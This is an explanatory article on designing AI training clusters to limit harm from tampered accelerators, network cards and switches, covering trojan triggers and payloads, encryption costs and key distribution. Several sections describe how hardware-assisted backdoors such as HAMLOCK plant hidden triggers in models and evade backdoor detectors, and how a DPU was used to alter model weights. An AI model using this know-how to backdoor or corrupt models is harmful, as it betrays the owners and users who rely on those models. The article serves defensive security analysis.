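# AI training clusters designed to limit harm from untrusted accelerator and network chips

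## What does it mean to distrust the chips in a training cluster?

An AI training cluster is a large group of computers that train a single model together. Accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), do most of the arithmetic. Other chips carry data between the accelerators: network interface cards (NICs), which connect a server to a network, and switches, which pass traffic from one cable to another. A cluster's owner buys nearly all of these chips from other companies. Most of those companies only design chips and pay a foundry, a factory that serves many designers, to make them. The owner can measure what a chip does but cannot see most of what is inside.

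Distrusting the chips means planning for the possibility that somebody in the supply chain altered some of them on purpose. An attacker who controls a chip might use it to steal the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), spoil the results of training, or stop the cluster from working. The cluster should be designed to limit these harms even though its owner does not know which chips were altered.

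### The parts of a cluster

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two layers of networking. The scale-up fabric connects the accelerators inside a server or rack through short, very fast links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. The scale-out network connects the racks to each other over InfiniBand or Ethernet. Each accelerator shares its package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which hold the training data, weights and gradients it is working on. Every server also has an ordinary processor, the host CPU, and a small baseboard management controller, through which administrators can restart the machine or replace its firmware without going through the operating system.

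Suppose a cluster of 100,000 accelerators trains a model whose weights take up 1 terabyte. The accelerators are divided into 100 replicas, which are groups of 1,000 that each hold one full copy of the model, so each accelerator stores about 1 gigabyte of weights. The cluster size is realistic. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) presents software that Meta built for clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs. The replica size and the terabyte are round numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and they don't describe any real laboratory's system.

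### One training step

Training repeats the same step many times. Each step begins with the forward pass, in which each replica runs its own batch of training data through the model's layers. Each accelerator multiplies its inputs by its share of the weights and sends the intermediate results, called activations, to its neighbours over the scale-up fabric. A replica of 1,000 accelerators fills many racks, so some of this traffic also crosses the scale-out network. The pass produces a set of predictions and a loss, a single number that measures how wrong they were.

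The backward pass runs through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Because the replicas saw different data, the example cluster now holds 100 different gradients for the same model. It needs their average:

$$g = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{r=1}^{100} g_r$$

No single chip computes this. The 100 accelerators that occupy the same position in the 100 replicas hold gradients for the same gigabyte of weights, and they combine them among themselves. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) describes a common recipe. First comes a reduce-scatter, which leaves each participant with the finished sum for one slice of the weights, in this case 10 megabytes. Each participant then updates its slice, in the simplest form by

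$$w \leftarrow w - \eta g$$

where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. Finally, in an all-gather, the participants send each other their updated slices, and all 100 copies of the model agree again. If gradients take up as many bytes as weights, and the accelerators pass data around a ring, each one sends about 1 gigabyte in each of the two exchanges. Across the example cluster that comes to roughly 200 terabytes for one step.

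The all-gather matters for security because it puts the weights themselves on the network at every step, so whoever controls a NIC does not need to reconstruct the model from gradients. In the example, one accelerator's NIC handles that accelerator's whole gigabyte of updated weights each time. That gigabyte is a thousandth of the model, so a thief who wants the whole model needs a tap at each of the 1,000 positions. The tap for each position can be in any of the 100 replicas, since they all hold the same weights.

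Some clusters also let the switches do part of the summing, which is called in-network reduction. A switch adds up the gradients that arrive on its ports and forwards only the total. This reduces traffic but requires the switch to read the gradients.

### What each chip can read

Nearly all of this traffic is plaintext unless the owner encrypts it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a device for recording what enters and leaves a data centre, notes that unencrypted communication inside data centres is not unusual. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) notes that during inference, the use of a finished model, the weights sit in plaintext in host memory and on the links between chips unless they are specially protected. Training also exposes gradients, continuously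 for weeks or months.

| Chip | What it handles in plaintext | What a hostile copy could change |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator and its memory | Its share of the weights, plus activations, gradients and training data | Any result it computes |
| Scale-up switch | Activations, and any weights or gradients that cross the rack | The same data in transit |
| NIC | Its server's scale-out traffic, including updated weights | The same data in transit |
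| Scale-out switch | The traffic of every server whose data passes through it | The same data, and the sums if it does in-network reduction |
| Host CPU | Training data, and weights if it loads or saves them | The software that it sends to the accelerators |
| Management controller | Temperature, power draw and similar readings | Firmware and boot settings |

Encryption can remove the middle rows of this table. The first row is harder, because an accelerator normally has to compute on unencrypted data. Fully homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic directly on encrypted data, but the survey *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok et al., 2024) reports that its slowness has kept it from wide use, and that one recurring clean-up operation can take up to 95% of the running time in neural network workloads. Accelerators used for frontier training therefore have access to the unencrypted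 data they compute on.

### Triggers and payloads

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) divides it into a trigger, which sets the condition that activates the trojan, and a payload, which does the harm. A combinational trigger fires when certain signals inside the chip simultaneously take certain values. A sequential trigger fires after a series of events over many clock cycles, often using a counter. For example, a 56-bit counter that advances two billion times a second takes about 14 months to fill if the chip stays powered, longer than any factory test. Lee and colleagues describe triggers that respond to a rare input value, a sequence of such values, or repeated reads of one memory address. Some trojans are always on, but they are rare because ordinary testing would probably reveal them.

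*TrojanLoC* (2025), which uses language models to find trojans in chip designs, sorts their payloads into those that change a chip's function, leak information, deny service or degrade performance. For a training cluster, the last two are convenient to treat as one category, leaving three.

- A leaking payload copies the weights, or the keys that protect them, to a place where the attacker can collect them. It needs a route out of the building, and an accelerator deep inside a cluster seldom has one of its own.
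- A corrupting payload returns wrong numbers. Crude errors could ruin a training run, while chosen errors might plant a behaviour in the model without making it visibly worse.
- A disabling payload stops the chip or slows it down. This is the simplest of the three for an attacker, since it requires neither a way out nor any understanding of the model.

Researchers have built trojans of all these kinds, mostly in small laboratory designs. *HAMLOCK* (2025), which presents an attack split between a model and the chip that runs it, acknowledges that such incidents have not been widely observed on deployed deep-learning accelerators.

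An ordinary defect can also make a chip return a wrong result without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. Guo and Tomlinson write that many defective chips escape today's manufacturing tests. A wrong sum caused by a defect looks the same from the outside as one caused by a trojan. But defects occur without regard to what would do the most damage, whereas an attacker picks the moment and the error, and may pick ones that the owner's checks tend to miss.

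### Why buyers cannot simply inspect the chips

Functional testing, which means feeding a chip inputs and checking its outputs before installing it, can show that the chip does its job but cannot rule out hidden behavior. It works well against clumsy trojans but badly against those with rare triggers. If a trojan activates only on one particular 128-bit value, the 100,000 accelerators in the example cluster, splitting the work and each trying a billion values every second, would need about 10<sup>17</sup> years to try every possible value.

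Side-channel testing looks for physical traces of extra circuitry, for instance in a chip's power consumption. Lee and colleagues note that many such methods compare the suspect chip with a "golden" one known to be clean. This is a serious limitation when the foundry is the suspect, because if it altered every copy, there is no clean one to compare against. They also cite work that combines fine-grained sensing with machine learning to avoid the need for a golden chip. Attackers can also limit the size of the traces. *HAMLOCK* notes that a trojan must keep its area, delay and power within the normal variation of the fabrication process to go unnoticed, and trojan designers work within those limits.

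A laboratory can also strip a chip layer by layer, photograph it and reconstruct the design. This destroys the chip, so the findings apply to that sample and, at best, to others made from the same masks (the stencils that print a chip's layers). The buyer also needs the vendor's confidential layout for comparison. Some trojans don't alter the layout's visible shapes. Dopant-level trojans, for example, change the electrical properties of individual transistors without moving any wires. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* covers another kind, which hides inside standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that designers assemble into a chip, so checking how the cells connect would not reveal it.

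*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the countermeasures available from design through fabrication and finds that "no single technique provides sufficient protection". Cankaya and colleagues, who rely on that survey, interpret this as a lack of assurance against a high-capability adversary. They list malicious circuit blocks from outside suppliers, dopant-level trojans and the substitution of a die (the bare piece of silicon) inside a package, and add that an owner can patch none of these after deployment. Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several methods, with the strictest checks on the chips whose compromise would do the most harm. These checks should make an attack harder and more expensive, but they cannot justify trusting every chip, so the design of the cluster has to provide some of the protection.

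### One unit, one vendor, one foundry

How much the design can do depends mostly on how many chips are bad, and that depends on where the attacker got in.

In the smallest attack, the attacker tampers with a single unit, perhaps by swapping a die during packaging or replacing a part in transit. In the example cluster, one bad accelerator affects one of the 100 replicas and holds a thousandth of the weights. The other 99 replicas produce untampered gradients, so the owner has many to compare against.

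At the next scale, the cluster's owner distrusts one vendor's design. An insider at the vendor, or a supplier of a licensed circuit block, adds the trojan before fabrication, so every copy of the product carries it. If the owner bought all its accelerators from that vendor, all 100,000 are suspect. If the owner had split the order evenly between two vendors, 50 replicas would be bad and 50 good, and a disagreement between the halves would reveal a problem without showing which half was right. A vendor's trojan could also be in the NICs alone, compromising every path between servers but leaving the accelerators sound. Encryption between accelerators would then help in a way it would not if the accelerators carried the trojan.

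A foundry compromise has the widest potential reach, because one foundry may fabricate accelerators, NICs, switches and security chips for competing brands. An attacker there works from layout files rather than the original design, and Lee and colleagues observe that someone can modify the masks without fully understanding the chip. Each product has its own masks, so an attacker must change each one separately. The compromise could therefore affect one product or a large part of the cluster, and in the worst case using a second vendor offers no protection. Two findings suggest that larger-scale compromises deserve attention. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk of trojans mainly in the early stages of design and manufacturing, and Guo and Tomlinson describe the supply chain for AI hardware as concentrated and poorly secured.

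An attacker at a foundry could put a trojan in every chip and, depending on the trigger, activate it in a single accelerator, so that the fault looks like an ordinary defect, or in all of them at once. The number of chips that have misbehaved so far is therefore a poor guide to how many could misbehave.

### The trusted computing base and common-mode failure

Every security claim about a cluster depends on some parts behaving as specified. Security engineers call this set of parts the trusted computing base. "Trusted" means that the claim relies on the part, whether or not the part is trustworthy. The set differs from claim to claim. Keeping the weights secret from a hostile switch may depend only on the accelerators and the keys they use, while the correctness of the training result depends on whatever computed or checked it.

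*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, explains that earlier systems protected data inside the CPU package, while NVIDIA's extends the trust boundary to include the GPU. The PCIe link between the two stays outside the boundary, and the system treats it as hostile. This helps a customer who distrusts the operator of a rented machine, but it does much less for an owner who distrusts the GPU, because the mode relies on the GPU being trustworthy. Outsiders also have trouble checking most of the relevant components, which are either built into the GPU or available only as compiled programs. Cankaya and colleagues instead try to reduce the number of components that must be trusted. With their recording device, the operator and the inspector never have to trust the same processor, and passive optical splitters, which divide a beam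 of light, let one side check what the other side's equipment sends.

Another way to rely less on any one chip is to do the same work twice and compare. Suppose that each copy is wrong with probability *p* for reasons of its own, and that with probability *q* some shared cause makes both wrong in the same way. The chance that both are wrong is then

$$P = q + (1-q)\,p^2$$

A third copy reduces *p*² to *p*³, and further copies shrink that term again, but the chance that all copies fail never falls below *q*, the chance of a common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats every copy at once. For accidental defects *q* may well be small, but for a trojan it depends partly on the attacker, and nobody can measure it in advance.

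Lee and colleagues describe a trojan detector that adds one spare processing element to a chip and has it repeat the work of each of the others in turn. A mismatch indicates tampering. If the trojan is in the element's design and is triggered by a particular input value, the comparison misses it, because both elements receive that value and return the same wrong answer. A trojan triggered by a counter is more likely to be caught, because the two elements' counters may disagree, so that it fires in only one of them. Similarly, running a calculation on two rival vendors' accelerators guards against a trojan in either vendor's design, but if one foundry fabricated both chips, an attacker there could still make them fail together.

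## What could a tampered accelerator, network card or switch do?

The harm a hostile chip can do depends on which data reaches it and what it connects to. Besides ordinary network cards (NICs), some servers contain a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. It takes over networking, storage and security work from the host CPU, so it often has wider access to the server than an ordinary NIC.

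### Access and obstacles by position

Each case in the table involves one hostile chip and links that the owner has not encrypted. Each cell lists the access an attacker would have from that position, then what the attacker would still lack.

| Position | Leak the weights | Corrupt the results | Disable the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Holds its own share of the weights. Lacks the rest of the model and a route out of the building. | Can alter anything it computes, including updated weights it sends to other replicas. Lacks the knowledge of the model that a chosen effect would need. | Can halt or slow down while the others wait. Lacks any hold over chips without a trojan. |
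| NIC or DPU | Carries updated weights at every step, and a DPU may also reach host memory. Lacks the weights at other positions and a permitted destination outside. | Can alter data in transit, and a DPU perhaps data in memory. Lacks access to work inside the accelerator. | Can cut off its own server. Lacks direct control of other servers. |
| Scale-up switch | Carries activations and any weights that cross the rack. Lacks a cable to any outside network. | Can alter what the accelerators in a rack exchange. Lacks a view of the arithmetic inside them. | Can separate the accelerators in its rack. Lacks reach beyond the rack. |
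| Scale-out switch | Carries the updated weights of many servers. Lacks traffic on other paths and a permitted route past the cluster's boundary. | Can alter weights in transit, and the totals if it sums gradients. Lacks knowledge of the model. | Can cut off many racks. Lacks control of spare paths around it. |

Even with encrypted links, a hostile switch could still drop traffic.

How much of the model a switch could leak depends on which accelerators it serves. Suppose a scale-out switch serves 64 of them. If all 64 belong to one replica of the example cluster, each holds a different gigabyte of the model, and the switch carries 6.4% of the model at every all-gather. If they occupy the same position in 64 different replicas, they all hold the same gigabyte, and the switch carries only 0.1% of the model. Owners choose the layout mainly for speed, but it also determines how many switches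 a thief would have to control to steal the model. If the switches were compromised at the foundry, the layout hardly matters, because every switch may be hostile and the attacker needs only a way to get the data out.

A DPU may come closest to having a route between the GPU network and the outside. NVIDIA describes its BlueField-4 DPU as a single trusted control point for traffic entering and leaving a data centre and for traffic between GPUs. Controlling both from one chip makes it easier to apply the same security rules everywhere, provided that nobody has tampered with the chip. A trojan in it would have access to both networks, but it would still have to get past any limits the owner places on outbound data at the cluster's boundary.

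Disabling a cluster is much easier. In the training step described earlier, the replicas cannot finish averaging their gradients until every participant has delivered its part, so one stalled accelerator can hold up 100,000 until the software detects the fault and routes around it. An accelerator that runs slowly delays every step and is harder to detect. Stopping thousands of chips at once requires a common trigger, such as a counter or an outside signal. The public dispute over "kill switches" is about this possibility.

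A disabling payload could also work gradually. Heidary and Joardar, in *Aging Attack on Systolic Array-based AI accelerators via NBTI-Induced Aging*, studied accelerators built around a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add units like the one in Google's TPUs. They found that a small wiring change speeds up the natural wear of the transistors, which lowers performance and raises energy use over time. An owner would see chips that aged badly and might replace them without suspecting the factory. If every accelerator carried the change, the replacements would age the same way.

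### How much corruption is enough

A single wrong bit can ruin a model. Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards* reports that University of Toronto researchers used an attack called GPUHammer to cut a model's accuracy from 80% to under 1% by flipping one bit in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000. Rowhammer attacks read the same memory cells so often that electrical interference changes a cell nearby. University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* explains that the flipped bit was in a weight's exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale, so the weight changed enormously. GPUHammer uses software on an untampered GPU, but it shows that a trojan would also need to change very little to corrupt a model.

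In training, one bad accelerator could also corrupt more than its own gradient. In the all-gather, 99 other accelerators load whatever updated slice it sends them, so it could alter the same 10 megabytes of weights in all 100 replicas of the example cluster. The other replicas would still compute their gradients correctly, but from the altered weights.

An error that wrecks the model would probably show up as a jump in the loss, and the owner could go back to an earlier saved copy. The owner would lose time and computing power, perhaps a great deal if it kept happening, but would at least know something was wrong. Smaller errors are more worrying because they could go unnoticed. *Tiny Changes, Big Drops*, by Grimsholm, Westergren and colleagues, describes six trojans that tamper with a model's parameters so that its accuracy falls gradually. The trojans were tested on LeNet-5, a small image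 classifier, running on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture. The model's accuracy fell to as low as 15.2%, while the added circuitry used at most about 0.30% of the chip's logic.

Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026), in *FINN-Tro*, also used an FPGA board, but they put the trojan into FINN, a tool that turns a trained neural network into a chip design. The trojan left the network and its weights unchanged. They tested six versions on two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for small photographs. Some versions acted on every fifth image and others on every image from the fifth onwards. The worst version cut accuracy from 92.96% to 10.12% on the digits and from 84.19% to 10.00% on the photographs, about the same as guessing among ten classes. The mildest lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The altered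 designs still ran at nearly full speed, and FINN's checks missed the trojan because they try a single input and then reset the design. This attack needed a dishonest insider or a compromised software supplier and did not involve a foundry.

### A backdoor split between the model and the chip

The trojans in *FINN-Tro* act on a schedule, whatever the input, whereas a backdoor gives the attacker's chosen answer only when the input contains a secret trigger. Ordinary backdoors sit entirely in a model's weights, where a defender can look for them. *HAMLOCK* (2025) splits the backdoor between the model and the chip, and neither part does harm alone. The attacker alters at most three neurons so that they respond very strongly to a small square in an image, but the model on its own still classifies the image correctly. The chip contains a small circuit that detects this response and a second one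 that pushes the final answer towards the attacker's choice.

The researchers tested the attack on four standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs), GTSRB (traffic signs) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). With one altered neuron, every model they tried gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer for every image that carried the square. With three altered neurons, the success rate ranged from 93% to 100%. Without the malicious hardware, the altered models gave the attacker's answer at most 0.6% of the time. Accuracy on normal images fell by less than three percentage points, and fell most on ImageNet.

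The extra circuitry took up at most 0.10% of the chip's area. It added at most 0.05% to power consumption in two of the three chip designs, and up to 3.4% in the third, which was unusually small and low-power. The circuit is the same size on any chip, so it takes up a smaller share of a larger one. On a data-centre GPU of about 800 square millimetres, the larger version would occupy about one eight-millionth of the area.

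The defences fared badly:

- Neural Cleanse and MNTD, which inspect a model for signs of a backdoor, never flagged the altered models.
- IBD-PSC and TED, which look for suspicious inputs using the model's internals, did no better than chance. They easily caught a conventional backdoor that used the same kind of square.
- STRIP and BBCal, which need only a system's inputs and outputs, also performed at about the level of chance, even when the researchers ran them on the complete system with the trojan active.
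- Retraining and pruning, which usually weaken a backdoor, left the success rate at 89% or higher.

This evidence has limited relevance to training clusters. The attack targets small custom chips that run finished models in phones, vehicles and other devices outside data centres, and the researchers explicitly excluded commercial GPUs. They used design software to estimate the circuit's size and power on an older 45-nanometre process, but did not manufacture a chip. They argued that hardware tests would fail to find the trojan, but did not run such tests.

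The attacker in *HAMLOCK* also has advantages that a foundry supplying a frontier laboratory would not. It knows the model's weights and can change them, because the victim either downloads an altered model or hands its own model to the chip's maker. When the chip is a general-purpose accelerator, the attacker must also control the vendor's software, which decides where on the chip each neuron runs. A training run starts from random weights and changes them at every step, so there are no altered neurons for the circuit to monitor. An attacker would have to plant them during the run or alter the finished model before deployment.

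Two chips can produce different results even when neither has been tampered with. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack that exploits the tiny rounding differences between accelerator types. The attacker adjusts a model's weights so that, for selected inputs, it gives one answer on the victim's production hardware and another on its development hardware. An investigator who compared the two might blame the chip instead of the altered weights.

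### A network chip that could reach the server's memory

In October 2026 Scripps News carried a CNN report on a demonstration by Eclypsium, a hardware security company. Its researchers, who already had access to a data processing unit (DPU), used it to change a model's weights in a server's memory. The altered model assigned a much higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, it told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the researchers said the user had no way of noticing it.

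Eclypsium's researchers attacked an NVIDIA computing platform whose chips had not been tampered with. The attacks relied on direct memory access, which lets a device read and write a server's memory without going through the host CPU. The attacker generally needs to be on a network that reaches either the DPU or the baseboard management controller, and the operator must have switched off certain security settings. Two independent experts reviewed the findings for CNN and found them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, considered the attacks fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks.

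NVIDIA did not dispute that the attack could work. A spokesperson told CNN that the company "did not identify anything the industry wasn't previously aware of" and that strong memory access protections could block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said their effect "depends on how they are configured and used". CNN did not name the settings involved, but the usual protection of this kind is the IOMMU, a unit that restricts which parts of memory each device can reach. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) covers two separate attacks that flipped bits in a GPU's memory to gain control of the host's memory. These also required the IOMMU to be off, which is the default setting in the BIOS, the firmware that starts a server.

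Eclypsium's demonstration mainly shows what an attacker can do from a DPU, since its attacker had to break into the DPU first. *Bootkit in front of a bootkit* shows one way to break in. Lyakhov bypassed the check that should let only approved software start on a BlueField-3 DPU, installed malicious code that loads before the DPU's operating system, and then attacked the host's memory. A trojan built into the DPU would give an attacker that control from the start, and replacing the firmware might not remove it. The IOMMU would still help because it belongs to the host and can refuse a hostile device's requests. But it has to let a network card read the data the card is supposed to send, which in training includes the updated weights.

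Data can also leak from links inside the server. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites a 2021 attack in which people with physical access to a GPU recovered entire neural networks from unencrypted PCIe traffic. A trojan in a chip on that link could read the same traffic without anyone visiting the server, though it would still have to send the copy to the attacker.

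### From laboratory trojans to frontier accelerators

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have put a trojan into an accelerator used for frontier training, or into any hardware while it was training a large language model. The closest is probably a 2026 *IEEE Micro* article by Dharavath and others on trojans in accelerators for transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. Ahmed and colleagues list it among recent attacks that severely reduce accuracy with very little extra hardware. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers behind *HAMLOCK*, said he expects its method to carry over to language models running on custom chips. His group is still working on that version.

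*Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, a 2025 review by Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, found that research on checking accelerator security had concentrated on popular types, especially GPUs. TPUs had received little attention, and some chips designed specifically for large language models had received none. The field also had no standard platform for such checks. The lack of published trojans on these chips is therefore weak evidence that they would be hard to attack. Researchers seldom have access to the designs, and few could afford to manufacture a modified copy of a leading accelerator.

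LeNet-5 has about 60,000 weights, while the example model has about 500 billion if each takes two bytes. The example model's size would make little difference to a disabling trojan. It would not protect against crude corruption either, because a wrong number in a critical place can damage a network of any size.

To corrupt a model's behaviour in a chosen way, an attacker needs to know the model. An image classifier has a short list of outputs with fixed meanings, so pushing one of them up produces a predictable mistake. A language model's behaviour is spread across many weights and many successive words, which makes a specific mistake harder to cause. Attackers in laboratory studies often start with knowledge that would be hard to get in practice. In *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), which concerns chips that imitate the pulses of biological neurons,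 the adversary designs the chip and also trains the customer's model. A foundry finishes an accelerator long before anyone trains the next frontier model on it, so a trojan aimed at that model would have to rely on features common to most models or receive instructions after installation, which requires a route into the cluster.

Training may also reduce the effect of some forms of corruption. If a trojan skewed results in the same way from the start of a run, gradient updates would adjust the weights to compensate, at least in part, and the finished model might perform worse on clean hardware than on the tampered chips. None of the trojan experiments above tested this, because they all attacked models that had already been trained.

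The trojans in *HAMLOCK*, *FINN-Tro* and *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* all corrupt results, and none copies weights out of a chip. These experiments therefore offer little direct evidence about weight theft, the threat that most concerns a laboratory with a valuable model.

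## Can encryption make a hostile switch or network card harmless, and what does it cost?

A hostile switch or network card can copy a model's weights because the weights usually pass through it in readable form. If the accelerators encrypted their data before sending it, the switch or card could copy only unreadable data, and the receiving accelerator could detect any change. Encryption can therefore prevent most of the leaks and corrupted results that network chips could cause, but it does little against a chip that stops working or refuses to deliver data. The protection also depends on keeping the keys out of the network chips, which hold them in many common products.

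### How authenticated encryption works

Most protocols for data centre links use AES-GCM, an algorithm that both hides data and reveals tampering. AES is a standard cipher that scrambles 16 bytes at a time under a secret key. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, explain the two parts of GCM. A counter mode does the encrypting, and a chain of multiplications produces an integrity tag, a short code that changes if anybody alters the data. A 4,096-byte packet goes through these steps:

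1. The sender and receiver agree on a session key *K*, a secret number that they use for a limited time and then discard. They normally use slower public-key cryptography to do this.
2. For each packet, the sender chooses a nonce *N*, a number it has never used before with that key. The packet's sequence number often forms part of it.
3. The sender splits the packet into 256 blocks of 16 bytes. For block *i* it computes $C_i = P_i \oplus \mathrm{AES}_K(N \,\|\, i+1)$, where $P_i$ is the readable block (the plaintext) and $C_i$ is the scrambled one (the ciphertext). The symbol ‖ joins the nonce to the counter, and ⊕ flips each bit of the data wherever the AES output has a 1.
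4. The sender computes a second secret, $H = \mathrm{AES}_K(0)$. It then works through the header fields that must stay readable, the ciphertext and a note of their lengths, one block $Y_j$ at a time: $X_j = (X_{j-1} \oplus Y_j) \cdot H$. The multiplication follows special rules for 128-bit numbers. The last *X*, masked with one more AES output, becomes the 16-byte tag.
5. The receiver computes the tag again from whatever arrived. If the two tags differ, it throws the packet away. If they match, it repeats step 3, which flips the same bits back.

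The tag alone does not stop replays. A hostile switch could record the packets carrying an accelerator's updated weights at one training step and resend them at the next, and the tags would still be valid because the accelerator produced them. The receiver therefore keeps a record of recent sequence numbers and rejects any packet whose number it has already accepted or that is too old for the record to cover. The switch cannot change a packet's sequence number without invalidating the tag.

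Two packets encrypted with the same key and nonce use the same AES outputs, so anyone who combines the two ciphertexts cancels those outputs and learns how the plaintexts differ. Petrie and Aarne (2025) warn in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that even one repeat could let an attacker work out a secret key. Fast links make accidental repeats more likely. A network card sending 4,096-byte packets at 800 gigabits per second would use every 32-bit sequence number in just under three minutes, so it needs frequent new keys or longer sequence numbers.

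### Where the key sits

MACsec, an Ethernet standard, encrypts traffic on a single cable. The port at one end encrypts each packet and the port at the other end decrypts it, so a switch decrypts everything that arrives and encrypts it again before sending it on. This protects against someone tapping the cable but not against a hostile switch. In the earlier example of a switch serving 64 accelerators from one replica, the switch could still copy 6.4% of the model at every step.

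Other protocols put the keys in the NICs, so the switches between them handle only ciphertext and the addresses needed for delivery. IPsec is the oldest. Google published its own protocol, PSP, in 2022. A PSP NIC can recalculate the key for each connection from one master key, so it doesn't have to store a huge table of keys. Ultra Ethernet, an industry design for AI networks, includes a security layer in which the NICs working on one job can derive their keys from a shared secret. All three protocols remove the switches from the trusted computing base but leave the NIC in it, because the NIC receives plaintext from the accelerator and makes or stores the keys.

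To protect data from a hostile NIC, the accelerator has to encrypt the data itself. NVIDIA's encrypted NVLink does this between GPUs within a server or rack, using circuits in the GPU's own links. A separate standard, PCIe link encryption, protects the connection between an accelerator and another device in the server. The receiving device decrypts the data, so a hostile NIC at the other end can read everything the accelerator sends it.

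*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, compares two similar designs for running finished models. In one, only the accelerator can use the key, so the host CPU passes along data that it cannot read. In the other, the CPU decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the accelerator, so the CPU also needs a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that other software on the machine cannot read. The paper does not cover the links between accelerators, which carry most of the sensitive data in training.

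| Protection | Chips that hold keys | Chips the owner must still trust with plaintext | Bytes added to a 4,096-byte packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Every port along the path | Accelerators, NICs and all switches | 24 to 32 (0.6–0.8%) |
| IPsec | NICs | Accelerators and NICs | 36, or 56 with an extra IPv4 header (0.9–1.4%) |
| PSP | NICs | Accelerators and NICs | 40 (1.0%) |
| Ultra Ethernet security | NICs | Accelerators and NICs | A header and a 16-byte tag |
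| PCIe link encryption | Accelerator and the device it connects to | Accelerator and that device | Uses PCIe's own packet format |
| Encrypted NVLink | Accelerators | Accelerators | Uses NVLink's own packet format |

The added bytes create little overhead for training, which mostly moves large blocks of data. They matter more for small messages, because 40 extra bytes increase the size of a 64-byte message by more than half.

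### Giving out keys to a whole cluster

A large cluster needs a way to give each accelerator the right keys without letting a network chip substitute its own. Petrie and Aarne describe a procedure for this. Their project, flexHEG, is mainly about letting AI developers prove to regulators or other countries how they use their accelerators. Each accelerator would have a guarantee processor, a small chip or circuit that checks its activity and, in their preferred design, sits on the path that all its data takes. The guarantee processors would set up the encrypted cluster as follows:

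1. The operator declares which devices may send data to which others, using a unique ID for each device.
2. Each guarantee processor reads this plan and lists the devices it needs to send data to.
3. It obtains the public keys of those devices. It can request them from an outside governance system, which returns the keys with a certificate of approval and may impose limits on bandwidth or time. Otherwise, it looks them up in a table stored locally.
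4. It generates a random AES-GCM session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key separately with each approved recipient's public key and sends out the results.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check that the sender has approval to communicate with them.
7. They load the key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

Public-key operations are slow, but the procedure only needs them when the cluster forms. In the example cluster, each accelerator averages its gradients with 99 others. If each one sent its session key directly to all 99, the cluster would need about 10 million public-key encryptions. If every accelerator had to communicate directly with every other, the cluster would need about 10 billion. Petrie and Aarne note that these encryptions could take significant work in very large clusters and that a central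 approval service would reduce it.

Each sender uses a single key for all its recipients, because training often sends the same data to many places. Every recipient therefore holds that key, so one compromised recipient could read everything the sender transmits or forge messages in its name. For example, a hostile accelerator working with a hostile switch could impersonate an honest accelerator and send false weights to the other 98 members of their group. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally sign a summary of its recent messages with its private key, which it never shares. Recipients could then detect a forgery, but only after the fact.

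The protection also depends on where the guarantee processor is. If it is part of the accelerator, the NIC and the switches handle only ciphertext. Petrie and Aarne also consider putting it in a modified or replacement NIC, which would be quicker to deploy on existing hardware. The owner would then have to trust the new NIC, though outsiders might be able to audit its design.

Steps 3 and 4 are the most attractive targets. Whoever supplies the table of public keys could insert one of its own and intercept every connection, so Petrie and Aarne propose that several parties watch the manufacturing, publish separate tables and let others compare them. In step 4, a trojan could make the session keys predictable. Encryption would appear to work normally, and every tag would be correct, but an attacker who recorded the ciphertext could read it. Attestation, a signed statement of the device's firmware,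 would not reveal a flaw built into the circuit.

### What a hostile switch can do with ciphertext

A switch without keys can still change the bits that pass through it, but the receiver would discard the altered packets. A guessed tag for a 4,096-byte packet would have roughly a one in 10<sup>36</sup> chance of being valid. With encryption, an attempt to corrupt the results therefore causes only a lost packet, which the sender transmits again. An owner who counts failed tags on each path should also be able to find the switch responsible, which is much harder when corrupted data enters the computation unnoticed.

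Even with encryption, a hostile switch can easily drop or delay packets. It could hold back traffic for a single accelerator just before the replicas average their gradients, leaving the rest of the cluster waiting, and the delay might look like ordinary congestion. Reordering packets does less harm, because the receiver can use sequence numbers to restore the order. Large AI networks often spread one transfer over many paths, so receivers must already handle packets that arrive out of order.

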